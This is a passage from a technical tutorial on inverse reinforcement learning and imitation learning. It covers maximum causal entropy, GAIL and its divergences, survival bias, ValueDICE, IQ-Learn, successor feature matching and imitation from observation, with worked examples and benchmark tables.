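On a road map, a turn always leads to the same street, but when actions have random results, the path also depends on luck. The 2008 method handles this only approximately, by assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer give an example where this approximation fails. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe route in two steps, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth $-100$. The path formula treats the agent as able to choose the lucky outcome, with a penalty of only $\log 2$. With steep enough discounting, it predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, although the safe route always has the higher expected return.

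The remedy came from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. *Causal entropy* counts only the randomness of the agent's own actions, given the states it has reached. In the discounted form that Gleave and Toyer use, it is

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} -\gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right].$$

For fixed weights, the learner now has to maximise its expected return plus its causal entropy. Let $V(s)$ be the largest total it can obtain from state $s$ onwards. If it takes action $a$ there, it gets the reward for $s$ and then, on average, the discounted value of the next state:

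$$Q(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Choosing among actions is the same problem as choosing among paths, with $Q(s,a)$ in place of $x_i$, so the solution is again a softmax:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

Because $V$ depends on the values of later states, one starts with a guess and applies the equations repeatedly until the values converge. Replacing the log of the sum with a maximum would give value iteration, a standard method for finding optimal policies. The shortcut is no longer attractive, because its value averages 1 and $-100$ before the softmax.

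The gradient is the same as before. A small change in $w$ alters the best achievable total by $\mu_L - \mu_E$ per unit, through the term that contains $w$. It also alters the best policy, but small changes to a policy that is already best have no first-order effect on the total. The correct multipliers minimise that total, so $w$ should move in the direction $\mu_E - \mu_L$. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) applies the same multipliers to discounted tasks that never end, and obtains a policy that does not depend on the time step.

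In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues also proved that a predictor using the maximum causal entropy policy minimizes its worst-case penalty when an opponent may choose any policy with the given averages. The penalty is minus the log of the probability the predictor gave to the actions taken. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends the maximum causal entropy principle to large populations in which each agent responds to what the others do on average.

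For the alternating expert in the two rooms, the calculation starts from weights of zero, so the learner is equally likely to stay or move. It spends $\tfrac32$ discounted steps in A and $\tfrac12$ in B. The expert's totals are $\tfrac43$ and $\tfrac23$, so the gradient is $-\tfrac16$ for A and $+\tfrac16$ for B. The adjustments continue until B's weight exceeds A's by $2\log 2$, or about 1.39. The learner then leaves A with probability $\tfrac23$ and B with probability $\tfrac13$, and its totals match the expert's. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm ended with weights of zero for the same expert.

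The learner can't exactly match the totals of the expert who moves to B and stays there, because a softmax with finite weights gives every action some probability. It can get as close as we like, but the weights grow without limit as it does. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows more generally that no finite reward makes an expert exactly optimal with an entropy bonus if the expert never takes some available action. To avoid this problem, the 2010 paper assumes that every action has some probability, and suggests allowing a small mismatch where that assumption fails.

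The maximum causal entropy model can learn from an imperfect expert. Ziebart and colleagues showed this in 2010 with a simulated helicopter, using five flights of 100 steps in which a noisy controller tried to hover. No cost function made flights with the same averages as these demonstrations optimal, and maximum margin planning learned a poor controller. The maximum causal entropy model matches the demonstrator's expected performance by design. Ziebart and colleagues then removed the model's randomness by using the optimal controller for the inferred cost, which often did better than the demonstrations under the true cost. The guarantee that it would do no worse relied on the cost being quadratic.

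### The general result

Ho and Ermon asked which policy results from inferring a reward and then optimising it, if the reward can be any function of state and action. With so much freedom the inference can overfit a limited set of demonstrations, so they added a penalty $\psi(R)$ on the reward. (They worked with costs, but the argument is the same with the signs reversed.) Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. Inference chooses the reward that minimises

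$$\max_\pi \left[H(\pi) + J_R(\pi)\right] - J_R(\pi_E) + \psi(R).$$

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which other policies have as little advantage over the expert as possible. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that maximises $H(\pi) + J_R(\pi)$ for that reward.

Ho and Ermon proved that these two steps together find the policy that minimises

$$D(\pi, \pi_E) - H(\pi), \qquad \text{where } D(\pi, \pi_E) = \max_R \left[J_R(\pi_E) - J_R(\pi) - \psi(R)\right].$$

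$D$ is the largest amount by which the expert can outscore the learner under any reward, after subtracting the penalty on that reward. A policy's expected return under a given reward depends only on its occupancy measure, so $D$ measures a distance between the expert's occupancy measure and the learner's. Inferring a reward and then optimising it is therefore an indirect way of matching the expert's visits, with some preference for random policies.

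The proof treats the problem as a game. One player picks a policy to make

$$L(\pi, R) = H(\pi) + J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_E) + \psi(R)$$

as large as possible, and the other picks a reward to make it as small as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the best reward for a player who has to commit first. Direct matching finds the best policy for a player who has to commit first, because the smallest value of $L$ for a given policy is $H(\pi) - D(\pi,\pi_E)$. It remains to show that the two procedures lead to the same policy:

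1. Describe each policy by its occupancy measure. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, and any average of two valid occupancy measures is valid too. Causal entropy is strictly concave, which means that averaging two different occupancy measures gives more entropy than the average of their entropies.
2. The penalty is convex, meaning that an average of two rewards never costs more than the average of their penalties. For a game that is concave for one player and convex for the other, a minimax theorem guarantees that the order of play does not matter. Both players can secure the same value, $v$.
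3. Let $\tilde R$ be the inferred reward and $\pi^*$ the directly matched policy. Since $\pi^*$ secures at least $v$ against every reward, $L(\pi^*, \tilde R) \ge v$. Since $\tilde R$ holds every policy to at most $v$, $L(\pi^*, \tilde R) \le v$. So $L(\pi^*, \tilde R) = v$, and no policy does better than $\pi^*$ against $\tilde R$.
4. Because of strict concavity, only one policy is best against $\tilde R$. Reinforcement learning on the inferred reward finds that policy, so it finds $\pi^*$.

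The pair $(\pi^*, \tilde R)$ is a *saddle point*, where neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

The penalty determines which distance the learner minimises. Several earlier methods correspond to a penalty of zero for some rewards and infinity for all others:

| Rewards allowed | Resulting distance |
|---|---|
| Every reward | Zero for an exact match, otherwise infinite |
| Weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1 (Abbeel and Ng) | Length of the difference between the feature expectations |
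| Weighted sums of features, with non-negative weights that sum to 1 (Syed and Schapire) | The learner's largest shortfall on any one feature |

In the first row, the learner must match the expert exactly. If their visits differed at even one state-action pair, a reward on that pair could make the expert's advantage arbitrarily large. Ho and Ermon also proved this case directly. The problem is to maximise causal entropy subject to the constraint that the learner visits each state-action pair as much as the expert does. The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers of these constraints. Only one policy satisfies all the constraints, so entropy doesn't affect which policy is selected. It does ensure that optimising the inferred reward leads only to that policy.

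In the other rows, the limit on the weights also limits the prices, and the learner may match the expert less closely to gain entropy. Matching the alternating expert in the two rooms requires a price difference of 1.39. Weights of length 1 allow a difference of up to $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, so the learner can still match exactly. It could not exactly match an expert that required a larger difference. Ho and Ermon note that allowing larger weights reduces the influence of entropy.

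This duality also explains why older methods were slow. They adjusted the reward a little, solved a complete reinforcement learning problem with it, compared the learner's state visits with the expert's, and repeated the process.

### A price, not necessarily a motive

The inferred reward is whichever one makes the learner match the expert in a particular environment. Suppose the door between the two rooms sticks, so that a quarter of attempts to change rooms fail. B's weight must now exceed A's by 2.92 instead of 1.39 to produce the same totals of $\tfrac43$ and $\tfrac23$, because those totals are harder to reach.

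The inferred reward can still be informative. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, when some reward makes the expert optimal, inference without a penalty finds all such rewards and no others. If the expert maximises a reward plus causal entropy, the true reward is one of them. But the calculation does not require the expert to have this goal. If the alternating expert were a guard who wanted to check the rooms in turn and had no preference between them, the inferred reward would still favour B by 1.39.

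For any expert who takes every action with some probability, one solution is simply

$$R(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s).$$

Under this reward $V(s)$ is zero in every state, because the expert's action probabilities sum to one, and the softmax returns the expert's own policy. So a reward can reproduce the behaviour perfectly and be no more than a restatement of it. (Many other rewards are equivalent to this one in the original environment, though not necessarily elsewhere.)

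Hidden rules can also distort the inferred reward. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, an expert repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, plus an entropy bonus. The expert would choose the better action 88% of the time, but a safety rule limits it to 75%. An observer who doesn't know about the rule infers a reward difference of about 1.1 instead of 2. A learner trained on that inferred reward matches the expert exactly, but would still choose the better action only 75% of the time without the rule.

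Economists have studied the same equations under the name dynamic discrete choice, as Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) explain in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*. In these models, the agent's choices look random only because the observer can't see everything that affects them. The inferred rewards are the same whether the agent randomises or the observer lacks information. However, economists usually want to predict how people will respond to a change, such as a coupon, so they need the exact reward and must make extra assumptions to determine it. Kang and colleagues conclude that imitation is strictly easier than estimating the reward. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey note in an extended abstract, also titled *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that a learner can do nearly as well as the expert even when the data cannot determine the reward.

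### Why an exact match to the data is useless

The unpenalised result assumes that we know the expert's occupancy measure. In practice we have a finite set of demonstrations, which in a large environment miss most state-action pairs. The estimated share of visits for each missing pair is zero, so a learner that matched the estimates exactly would never visit those pairs. Ho and Ermon point out that it would avoid them only because of a lack of data.

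The taxi training set had about 1,850 trips. Even if every trip had used 100 transitions and no two trips had shared any, they would have covered only about a fifth of the 900,000 transitions in Pittsburgh's road network. Exact matching would have prevented the learner from using any of the others. It would also have required a separate constraint for every transition, whereas Ziebart and colleagues matched only 22 averages.

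When outcomes are random, an exact match may not be possible. If the sticking door opens three times out of four on average but happened to open nine times out of ten during the demonstrations, the recorded visits might violate the conservation law. No policy could then reproduce them, and without a penalty the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints would grow without limit.

Restricting the rewards avoids these problems, because the learner then has to match only the differences that an allowed reward can detect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculated how many demonstrations are sufficient if the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. With features between $-1$ and $1$, the number is

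$$\frac{32}{\epsilon^2} \ln \frac{2d}{\delta},$$

provided each demonstration is long enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's return plus entropy, scaled by $1-\gamma$, then falls short of the expert's by no more than $\epsilon$. For 10 features, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, this comes to about 19,000 demonstrations, however many states there are. With an entropy bonus, the same data also limit how far the learner's action probabilities can differ from the expert's, on average over the states the expert visits.

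But such a guarantee holds only if the features can express the expert's reward. Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allows almost any reward without requiring an exact match to the sample. The penalty they chose led to their adversarial algorithm.

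## How is matching done when there are too many states to count?

The state of a walking robot is a list of joint angles and speeds, each of which can take any value in a range. The robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so counting visits would show no overlap between learner and expert, however similar their behavior. Ho and Ermon replaced counting with a classifier, a neural network called the *discriminator*, which estimates the probability that a given state-action pair came from the expert and not the learner. If even the best possible discriminator does no better than chance, the learner and expert have the same distribution of state-action pairs.

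### The GAIL algorithm

Let $D(s,a)$ be the discriminator's estimate. (Ho and Ermon label the two sources the other way round, which makes no difference to the method.) Training adjusts the discriminator to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_L}[\log(1-D(s,a))],$$

the standard objective for a classifier with two classes. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) then works as follows:

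1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly, so that it separates these pairs better from the expert's.
3. Give each recorded pair the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$, which is high where the discriminator suspects the expert, and adjust the policy slightly towards a higher return.
4. Go back to step 1.

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from photographs. Because steps 2 and 3 are both small, GAIL, unlike older methods, never solves a complete reinforcement learning problem inside the loop. The estimated gradient in step 3 is noisy, so Ho and Ermon used an optimiser that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

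In the duality between rewards and visits, GAIL allows any positive reward $r(s,a)$ and applies a penalty of $r - \log(1-e^{-r})$, averaged over the expert's state-action pairs. The penalty is very large when the rewards on those pairs are close to zero, and smallest when $r = \log 2$. For large rewards it is close to $r$ itself, so it cancels almost all of the gain from raising the expert's score further.

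### The best discriminator

At any one pair, the discriminator's objective is $\rho_E \log D + \rho_L \log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_L(s,a)}, \qquad \frac{D^*}{1-D^*} = \frac{\rho_E}{\rho_L}.$$

A good classifier therefore reveals the ratio of the two occupancy measures, although nobody has estimated either of them.

In the two-room example, the expert moves to B and stays there, splitting its discounted time evenly between the rooms. A learner that alternates spends $\tfrac23$ of its discounted time in A and $\tfrac13$ in B. Given only the room, the discriminator outputs $\tfrac37$ in A and $\tfrac35$ in B. The resulting rewards are 0.56 in A and 0.92 in B, which push the learner towards B, where it spends less time than the expert. Once the shares match, the discriminator outputs $\tfrac12$ in both rooms and both rewards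 are $\log 2$, or 0.69.

In any environment, the best discriminator at a perfect match outputs one half at every pair that the learner and expert visit, so the reward is constant there. During training, the reward reflects the learner's current mistakes and fades as the learner corrects them. The final discriminator therefore gives no information about what the expert valued, and a new agent trained on it would have no reason to prefer room B. The final reward in maximum causal entropy methods looks informative because it has to counteract the pull towards random behaviour. Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight to zero on eight of their nine tasks, so the reward had no such pull to counteract in those tasks.

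### Nine control tasks

For each task, Ho and Ermon trained an expert on the true reward and recorded demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with two methods whose rewards were restricted to weighted sums of features, one using Abbeel and Ng's class of rewards and the other Syed and Schapire's. The policy networks were the same size throughout, and all methods that interacted with the environment did so for the same amount of time. The table shows average scores with the fewest demonstrations they tried, where higher is better. "Feature matching" is the method using Abbeel and Ng's class.

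| Task (demonstrations) | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (1) | 19 | 200 | 72 | 200 | 200 |
| Acrobot (1) | −200 | −75 | −131 | −133 | −77 |
| Mountain Car (1) | −200 | −99 | −137 | −101 | −102 |
| HalfCheetah (4) | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Hopper (4) | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| Walker (4) | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 |
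| Ant (4) | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid (80) | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |
| Reacher (4) | −43 | −4 | −11 | not reported | −67 |

Feature matching did about as well as GAIL on Cartpole, Mountain Car and Hopper, but it scored far below a random policy on Ant, a four-legged robot whose state has 111 dimensions. As the number of demonstrations rose to 25, its score on Ant fell to −5,122, while GAIL's rose to 4,133. Syed and Schapire's class also did badly on Ant, scoring −3,271. Ho and Ermon blame such failures on reward classes too narrow to express what the expert is doing, the same weakness as in the example of the missing lane feature.

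On Reacher, in which an arm has to touch a target, cloning won. GAIL did worse than random with four demonstrations, and an entropy bonus improved its score only to −32. With 11 demonstrations the two methods were nearly level, at about −6, and with 18 cloning was again slightly ahead (−4.8, against −5.0 for the best version of GAIL). So GAIL's advantage is large but not universal. (A comparison that controls for other differences between the two methods needs a separate discussion.)

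GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Training used 25 million state-action pairs on most of the robot tasks and 75 million on Humanoid, about as many as were used to train the experts from the true reward.

### What each measure of difference penalises

With the best discriminator, GAIL minimises the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. Other distances and divergences are also zero at an exact match, but which imperfect learner is closest depends on which one is used.

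Suppose an obstacle blocks the middle of three lanes, and the expert passes it on the left half the time and on the right the other half. One learner always passes on the left. Another chooses each lane equally often, so it hits the obstacle a third of the time. The last learner always hits it.

| Measure | Always left | Even spread | Always middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.41 | infinite |
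| Reverse KL | 0.69 | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.43 | 0.26 | 1.39 |
| Gap in average lane position | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Transport distance | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

The first three rows are *f-divergences*, which compare the two distributions by averaging a convex function of their ratio at each state. Forward Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) averages $\log(\rho_E/\rho_L)$ over the expert's visits, so it is infinite if the expert visits a state the learner never visits. Reverse KL averages $\log(\rho_L/\rho_E)$ over the learner's visits, so it is infinite if the learner visits a state the expert never visits. Jensen–Shannon compares each distribution with the average of the two. In Ho and Ermon's scaling, it can't exceed $2\log 2$, about 1.39.

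The method in the table's fourth row belongs to a family that searches a class of test functions for the one whose average differs most between learner and expert. Each test function serves as a possible reward, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. The only test function in the table is lane position, numbered $-1$, $0$ and $1$, which can't detect the crashes.

*Optimal transport*, in the last row, measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of sand. Zhu and colleagues stress that the result depends on the *ground cost*, which is the work needed to move a unit of probability from one state to another. With a ground cost of one per lane, the even spread looks best. If moving into or out of the middle lane cost five, the three distances would be 1, 1.67 and 5, and the driver who always goes left would be closest. But an engineer has to know that the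 middle lane is special to set that cost, and imitation was meant to avoid writing down such knowledge.

Used alone, only reverse KL favors the safe driver. It would also allow a learner that never discovers the right-hand route, which matters if the left one is sometimes closed.

### Turning a ratio into a reward

Each f-divergence leads to a different reward for the same discriminator. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compares four of these rewards, written in terms of $\ell = \log(\rho_E/\rho_L)$. The last three columns give the reward when the expert visits a pair half as often as the learner, equally often, and twice as often.

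| Algorithm | Divergence | Reward | Half | Equal | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon | $\log(1+e^{\ell})$ | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| AIRL | Reverse KL | $\ell$ | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| GAIL-heuristic | Unnamed | $-\log(1+e^{-\ell})$ | −1.10 | −0.69 | −0.41 |
| FAIRL | Forward KL | $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | 0.35 | 0 | −1.39 |

FAIRL's reward looks backwards because it penalizes the learner for visiting pairs it should visit more often. The formula treats the ratio as fixed, even though it changes with the policy. In *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026) derived the exact gradient for any f-divergence between state distributions. For forward KL, this gradient amounts to using the ratio $\rho_E/\rho_L$ itself as the reward, which is highest in states the learner visits too rarely.

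One application of the method is to image generators that turn noise into a picture in many small steps. The state is the unfinished picture and its noise level, the action is a setting such as how strongly to follow the requested label, and the "expert" is a collection of real images with noise added. This expert provides no actions, so behavioral cloning can't be used. On one standard set of images, a single training run needed up to 18 times less computation than an exhaustive search over settings.

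The sign of the reward also matters if the agent can end the run. Adding a constant to every reward can then change which behavior is best, although it has no such effect in a run that never ends. Suppose the expert reaches a goal on its fifth step, the episode stops there, and the discount factor is 0.9. A learner that matches the expert gets 0.69 per step from GAIL, for a return of 2.84. A learner that wanders forever among states the expert visits half as often as the learner does gets only 0.41 per step, but its return is 4.05. Wandering has the lower return only if the expert visits those states less than about a third as often as the learner. With the GAIL-heuristic reward, the five good steps give a return of −2.84, so the learner would do better to crash on the first step, for a return of −1.10.

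Researchers call this *survival bias*. Chirra and colleagues found that AIRL did slightly better than GAIL on simulated robots, where every episode lasted 1,000 steps. But AIRL and GAIL-heuristic did poorly on simplified Atari games, which can end early, probably because their mostly negative rewards encouraged the agent to lose quickly. The bias can also make a method look better than it is. In several of the 2016 tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls, so any positive reward teaches it to stay upright.

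The problem comes from the implementation, since the theory assumes that runs go on forever. A program that stops adding up rewards when an episode ends in effect assigns zero reward to everything afterwards. The usual fix is to add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and to have the discriminator score it like any other state.

Even with a suitable sign, training can be unstable, because each network's target changes as the other network learns. Chirra and colleagues tried GAIL on the game Asterix with several standard ways of restraining the discriminator. The results ranged from 0.22 to 1.44, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

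They then had a language model propose new reward formulas, and tested 200 of them on another game. The best formula was $\tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\,(1+\tanh \ell)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. At $\ell=-2$, which they associate with nearly random play, it gives a reward of 0.002, compared with GAIL's 0.13, so bad behaviour contributes less noise to training. It raised returns by 12.5% over GAIL on the game used for the search and did better overall on the other games. However, when they varied the restraint on the discriminator, it beat GAIL in only three of five cases. The formula also doesn't correspond to any f-divergence, so there is no proof that it leads to a match.

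### When the discriminator wins too easily

The best discriminator uses any visible difference between the expert's data and the learner's, whether or not it matters to the task. Suppose the expert's camera prints the date in a corner of every picture and the learner's camera doesn't. Then no picture appears in both sets of data, so the discriminator outputs zero for everything the learner does. The reward is always $-\log(1-0)=0$, and the learner can't raise it by changing its behaviour. With a weaker clue, such as a slight tremor in a human demonstrator's hand, the reward still varies with behaviour, but the learner is rewarded for copying the tremor. Engineers can hide irrelevant inputs or limit how sharply the discriminator's output may change, but first they have to know which details are irrelevant.

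Perfect separation can also occur without any such clue. Zhu and colleagues point out that early in training a learner often visits states the expert never saw, so the discriminator saturates just when the learner most needs guidance. If the expert is always in lane 1 of a wide road, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1.39 whether the learner is in lane 2 or lane 100. The transport distance is 1 for lane 2 and 99 for lane 100, so it still shows which way to go. The date stamp also interferes less with transport. If the ground cost adds up differences over the parts of the picture, the stamp adds the same amount to every comparison and leaves the rest of the signal intact.

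There are two common ways to turn the transport distance into a reward. The distance equals the largest gap between the learner's and the expert's average values of any test function whose values at two states differ by no more than the distance between those states. Some methods train a network under that limit and use its output as the reward, so they still need an adversary. Others compute a plan that assigns the learner's states to the expert's, and penalize each learner state by how far it is from the expert states it is assigned to. This needs no adversary, but the plan ignores the order in which the states occurred unless the designer adds timing constraints.

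Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, combined such plans with a physics simulator that can compute how a small change in an action would alter later states. Their learner compares a short stretch of its movement with several randomly chosen stretches of the expert's, gives the most weight to the closest, and follows the gradient of the transport cost through the simulator. They used eight demonstrations that did not include the expert's actions. On a humanoid driven by 152 simulated muscles, the method performed nearly as well as the expert, while adversarial methods performed far worse.

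Transport does not fully explain that result, because other transport methods that did not use the simulator's gradients also scored far lower. But it did contribute, since replacing it with a direct step-by-step comparison lowered the final score on all four tasks. The method requires a differentiable simulator, and Cândido Ramos and colleagues tested it only on repetitive movements such as running.

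### Learning from old data

GAIL needs so much practice partly because its discriminator has to see fresh samples from the current policy. A simple economy is to train it on a store of the learner's past experience, but the discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of old policies. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, found a way to remove the fresh samples without changing the goal. Their algorithm, ValueDICE, starts from a known formula for reverse KL:

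$$-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_L \,\|\, \rho_E) = \min_x \left\{ \log \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\!\left[e^{x(s,a)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_L}[x(s,a)] \right\}.$$

The best $x$ is $\log(\rho_L/\rho_E)$, up to a constant. Only the last term requires data from the learner. To remove it, they write $x$ in terms of another function $\nu$:

$$x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action the learner's policy would choose there. Along a run, the discounted sum of $x$ is on average

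$$(\nu_0 - \gamma\nu_1) + (\gamma\nu_1 - \gamma^2\nu_2) + \dots = \nu_0,$$

because everything after the first term cancels. The last term of the formula is therefore just $(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $\nu$ at the start of a run. The learner's policy now appears only in choosing $a_0$ and $a'$, which a computer can do without running the policy in the environment.

At the optimum, $\nu(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of $\log(\rho_L/\rho_E)$ from $(s,a)$ onward, which acts as a cumulative penalty for being where the expert is not. The policy learns to choose actions that keep $\nu$ low, so ValueDICE needs neither an explicit reward nor a separate reinforcement learning algorithm. Training is still adversarial, because $\nu$ minimises the same expression that the policy maximises.

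Kostrikov and colleagues tested ValueDICE on a ring of states where the demonstrations covered only three states. The learner returned from every other state to the part of the ring where the expert spent its time. On simulated robots with one demonstration each, ValueDICE matched or beat the method that trains on stored experience, except on the walker. GAIL made no progress with the same amount of practice.

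IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the contest between policy and reward. It relies on the softmax solution of maximum causal entropy, where $Q(s,a)$ determines the policy and the state values $V(s)$. Rearranging the definition of $Q$ gives the reward it implies:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

$Q$ therefore determines both the policy and the reward, so we can search for the best $Q$ instead of a saddle point. The method needs the expert's actions because it evaluates $Q$ at them.

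Chirra and colleagues say that both methods have a mixed record and that adversarial methods often do as well or better. Some of the evidence against IQ-Learn comes from tests by Jain and colleagues, who were promoting their own method.

### Successor feature matching

Jain and colleagues' method returns to matching average features. It sets the reward weights to the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. Among weight vectors of limited length, one pointing in this direction gives the largest gap between the expert's and the learner's expected reward, so the method can find the adversary's choice of weights by subtraction.

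The learner's feature expectations are hard to measure efficiently. *Successor features* are the expected discounted sums of each feature after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A network can learn them from single steps, because the sums at one step equal the present features plus the discounted sums at the next. Multiplying them by the feature weights gives the value of each action, which the policy needs in order to improve. The cancellation behind ValueDICE also lets the learner estimate its current feature expectations from old experience.

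The table shows returns, out of a maximum of 1,000, on six of the ten tasks after training with a single demonstration. The middle column gives the best result from three adversarial methods on each task, so it is a stronger baseline than any single method. Only IQ-Learn used the expert's actions.

| Task | IQ-Learn | Best adversarial method | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 1 | 782 | 649 |
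| Quadruped, jump | 261 | 506 | 799 |
| Quadruped, run | 175 | 434 | 672 |
| Quadruped, walk | 172 | 845 | 760 |
| Walker, flip | 25 | 914 | 857 |
| Walker, walk | 25 | 793 | 917 |

Successor feature matching had the highest return on six of the ten tasks. It was also less sensitive to the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. With a weaker algorithm, its return on the quadruped running task was 706, about the same as before, while two adversarial methods dropped from 434 and 289 to 107 and 94. Those methods also needed several stabilising tricks that successor feature matching did not.

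The method's results depend heavily on the features. Features from a network trained to predict the next state worked best overall, while features from a random, untrained network cut the return on the walker's walk task from 917 to 244. Features trained adversarially, to separate learner from expert, did better on three tasks, including the quadruped's run and walk, but they made stabilising tricks necessary again. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve exploration, so the learner still has to find its way to the states the expert visits.

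## How much of the behaviour does a matched distribution fix?

Matching guarantees the learner the expert's expected return, but policies that behave quite differently can also achieve that return. The learner must resemble the expert more or less closely depending on what it matches. The table lists the options from weakest to strongest, with an example of what each does not determine. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in a run.

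| What the learner matches | Behaviours that can still differ |
|---|---|
| Averages of a few features | Staying in the middle lane, or splitting time between the outer lanes |
| States | Walking clockwise or anticlockwise around a ring |
| Transitions from one state to the next | Walking or running between the same two rooms |
| State-action pairs | Flipping a coin once per run, or again at every step |
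| Whole trajectories | None, except in situations that never arise |

If the features depend only on the state, and the learner and expert face the same dynamics, a match in any row implies a match in all the rows above it.

### Recovering the policy

A policy is *stationary* if its action probabilities depend only on the current state, and not on the time or on what happened earlier. For a stationary policy, the share of time spent taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the share of time spent in $s$ multiplied by $\pi(a \mid s)$. Dividing one share by the other recovers the policy:

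$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')}.$$

Ho and Ermon rely on a theorem by Syed and colleagues that any non-negative $\rho$ obeying the conservation law is the occupancy measure of this stationary policy and no other. The formula rules out any other policy. Once the policy is fixed, the conservation law becomes one linear equation for each state. With a discount factor below 1, these equations have only one solution, so the policy's visits must match $\rho$.

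In the two-room example, an expert who changes rooms at every step has the same state distribution as a learner who leaves A half the time and never leaves B, but their visits to state-action pairs differ. The expert makes $\tfrac43$ discounted visits to "leave A" and none to "stay in A", while the learner makes $\tfrac23$ of each. The formula correctly gives a probability of leaving A of 1 for the expert and $\tfrac12$ for the learner.

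In a state the policy never visits, the formula divides zero by zero, so the policy could do anything there. This does no harm until something puts the learner in such a state.

### Walking round a ring

Suppose three rooms form a ring, and each run starts in a room chosen at random. One agent always walks clockwise, another always walks anticlockwise, and a third never moves. At every step, each agent is equally likely to be in any of the rooms, so all three have the state distribution $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. If the reward depends only on the room, they all earn the same expected return. But if the reward is 1 for each clockwise move and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9, the clockwise agent earns a return of 10 and the other two earn 0.

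The random start matters because starting every run in room 1 would give the two agents different distributions. With a discount factor of 0.5, the clockwise agent would then spend $\tfrac47$, $\tfrac27$ and $\tfrac17$ of its discounted time in rooms 1, 2 and 3, and the anticlockwise agent would spend $\tfrac47$, $\tfrac17$ and $\tfrac27$. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, each agent's shares for rooms 2 and 3 would differ by only about 0.003, which would be hard to detect from a few demonstrations.

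Transitions distinguish the two walkers completely, because the clockwise walker goes from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and the anticlockwise walker never makes any of these moves. Adding the direction of travel to the state would also distinguish them. A simulated robot's state usually includes its speeds, so a learner that matches only states learns more about a robot than about someone walking between rooms.

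### Imitation without seeing the actions

A video shows how a person moves but not the signals sent to the muscles. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, adapted GAIL to such recordings. In their method, GAIfO, the discriminator receives a state and the next state instead of a state and an action. Training is otherwise the same as in GAIL, so the learner still chooses its own actions and sees their effects. Several policies can produce the same transitions, which Torabi and colleagues accept because they want the learner to have the same effect on its environment as the expert, even if it uses different actions.

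On simulated control tasks, GAIfO did about as well as GAIL, which had access to the expert's actions. On tasks with image input, the discriminator received three consecutive frames, since a single frame doesn't show velocity. GAIfO fell short of the expert on these tasks but matched an agent trained on the true reward from the same kind of images, so the shortfall may come from learning from images rather than from the missing actions.

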